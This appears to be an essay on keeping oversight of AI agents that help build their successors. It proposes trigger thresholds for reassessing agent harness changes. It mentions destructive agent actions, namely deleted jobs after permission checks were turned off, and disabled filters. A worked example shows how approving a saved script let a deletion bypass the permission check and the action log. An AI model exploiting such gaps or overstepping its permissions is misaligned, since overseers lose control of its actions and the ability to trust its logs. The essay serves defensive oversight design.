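The August report rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. According to a news article on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, and that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In the system card for its model Mythos 5, Anthropic had judged the model to be well below its human engineers in AI research and reported that METR's outside testing supported this. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that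 the August report also covered a stronger model, called Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Rules that apply only at public release would not cover a model like Model 2, though it may well write more of the company's tooling than the released models do.

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, mainly because of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this part of the analysis covers intentional harm and explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. The loosened permission check was an honest mistake, as were most of the faults that people have found in AI-written tooling, so we can infer little about them from the low rating.

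Outside checks don't fill this gap. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this auditor could confirm that the company published every report on time and still not test any of its monitors.

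### Why speed is a poor trigger

People disagree about whether AI is speeding up AI research at all, and the thresholds depend heavily on the answer. METR's October estimate puts Anthropic at its threshold of doubled progress, but the plausible range extends well above and below it. Google's October report and its lab chief's November remarks also differ in emphasis, as do the two views in the Georgetown workshop report.

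Oversight can weaken even when progress is not accelerating. When Anthropic revised its threshold in July, it said that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But growth in computing power could slow, AI agents could take over most of the research to compensate, and the threshold would never be crossed. People would then understand much less of the work, and they could not tell this from the speed of progress.

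A fast pace shortens the time available to find a problem. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that misalignment could become more common and harder to understand, until people lost control of AI systems, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*).

Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks, and each generation helps build a successor that does so 1.5 times as often. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss the problem in the first model about 90% of the time. The test would have about an even chance of finding it after five generations and would almost certainly find it after ten, but by then the rate would be about one in 170, nearly 60 times the original. People would have several years to improve the test if a new generation arrived every year, but only a few months if one arrived every month.

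The 50% growth rate is invented, and nobody has measured a real one. Developers also correct faults between generations, so the rate could just as well fall. The example is a reason to keep testing, and to test more often when generations come faster.

### A list of triggers

A company that merges 20 harness changes a day can't run a full assessment for each one. It can decide in advance which changes need a full assessment and which need only a short test. It would compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

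| What to watch | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | A new system, a new kind of sensitive data, another agent, or any command that no longer needs its own approval | Test the barriers before release, and do a full assessment if a failure could cause harm that people can't undo |
| Logs, monitors and filters | Any change in what they cover | Plant known dangerous actions and confirm that each leaves a record and raises an alarm |
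| Success rate | A rise on held-out tasks at least half as large as the last new model brought | Full assessment |
| New abilities | The agent can now solve at least 5% of the held-out tasks that were out of its reach in ten attempts, counted as a share of all the tasks | Full assessment |
| Human involvement | The share of work that agents finish without help rises by ten points, or the share of planted faults that the checks catch falls by ten | Full assessment |
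| Unexpected failures | One serious failure that the last assessment did not anticipate | Pause the affected use, then do a full assessment |
| Time | Three months | Full assessment, even if nothing seems to have changed |

The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but they have to be large enough to measure. If the last new model raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, the threshold for a harness change is five percentage points. With 200 tasks per version, a version that is no better would still appear at least five points better about 16% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, this would happen about 1% of the time.

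The scoring program needs its own test. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran theirs on 50 solutions they knew to be correct, it failed 23. They fixed the main causes before testing any models. Otherwise, a later repair to the scoring program would have looked like a sudden improvement in the agent.

An ordinary program can check the first two rows by comparing permission files, network rules and log settings with those in the assessed version. People then only have to review the changes it flags.

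The real cases suggest how the list would work. The switched-off filters at Anthropic fall under the second row, and a planted request sent through the contractors' route would have shown at once that they were off. The deleted jobs are a harder case because the instructions that turned off the permission checks were old. A rule that responds only to changes could have missed them, which is why the list includes a three-month limit. OpenAI has already acted much as the sixth row recommends. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. However, these cases helped to shape the list, so they can't show how well it would work on new ones.

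### A borderline case

Suppose an engineer gives the agent a folder where it can save helper scripts and reuse them in later sessions. Its success rate on 1,000 held-out tasks rises from 60% to 63%, a gain below the five-point threshold. The agent gets no new network access, and the log settings stay the same. The change seems too small to meet the criteria in any row of the table.

The first row still applies. Approving the command `./helper.sh` now approves every command that the agent has saved in that script. The engineers test this by saving a script that lists the files in a test folder and then deletes one. The permission check allows the script to run, and the action log contains only the script's name, while the operating system's record includes the deletion. The engineers hold the release until each command inside a script has to pass the permission check separately. When they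 rerun the test, the check blocks the deletion and the log records the attempt.

They still have to decide whether the folder requires a full assessment. The three-point rise isn't enough to decide this, because the folder was empty when the test began. So they let the agent use the folder for two weeks in an isolated copy of the system, then give it ten attempts at each task. The assessed version had failed all ten attempts on 150 of the 1,000 tasks, and the new version solves 45 of those. Some of that gain is luck, since the assessed version solves 20 of the 150 when given ten more attempts. The folder therefore accounts for about 25 tasks, or 2.5% of the total.

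The gain of 25 tasks is half the 5% threshold, so the company can release the change without a full assessment. But the agent will keep adding scripts to the folder. If it gains another 25 tasks every two weeks, it will reach the threshold after four weeks of using the folder, and the engineers should repeat the test then instead of waiting for the three-month assessment.
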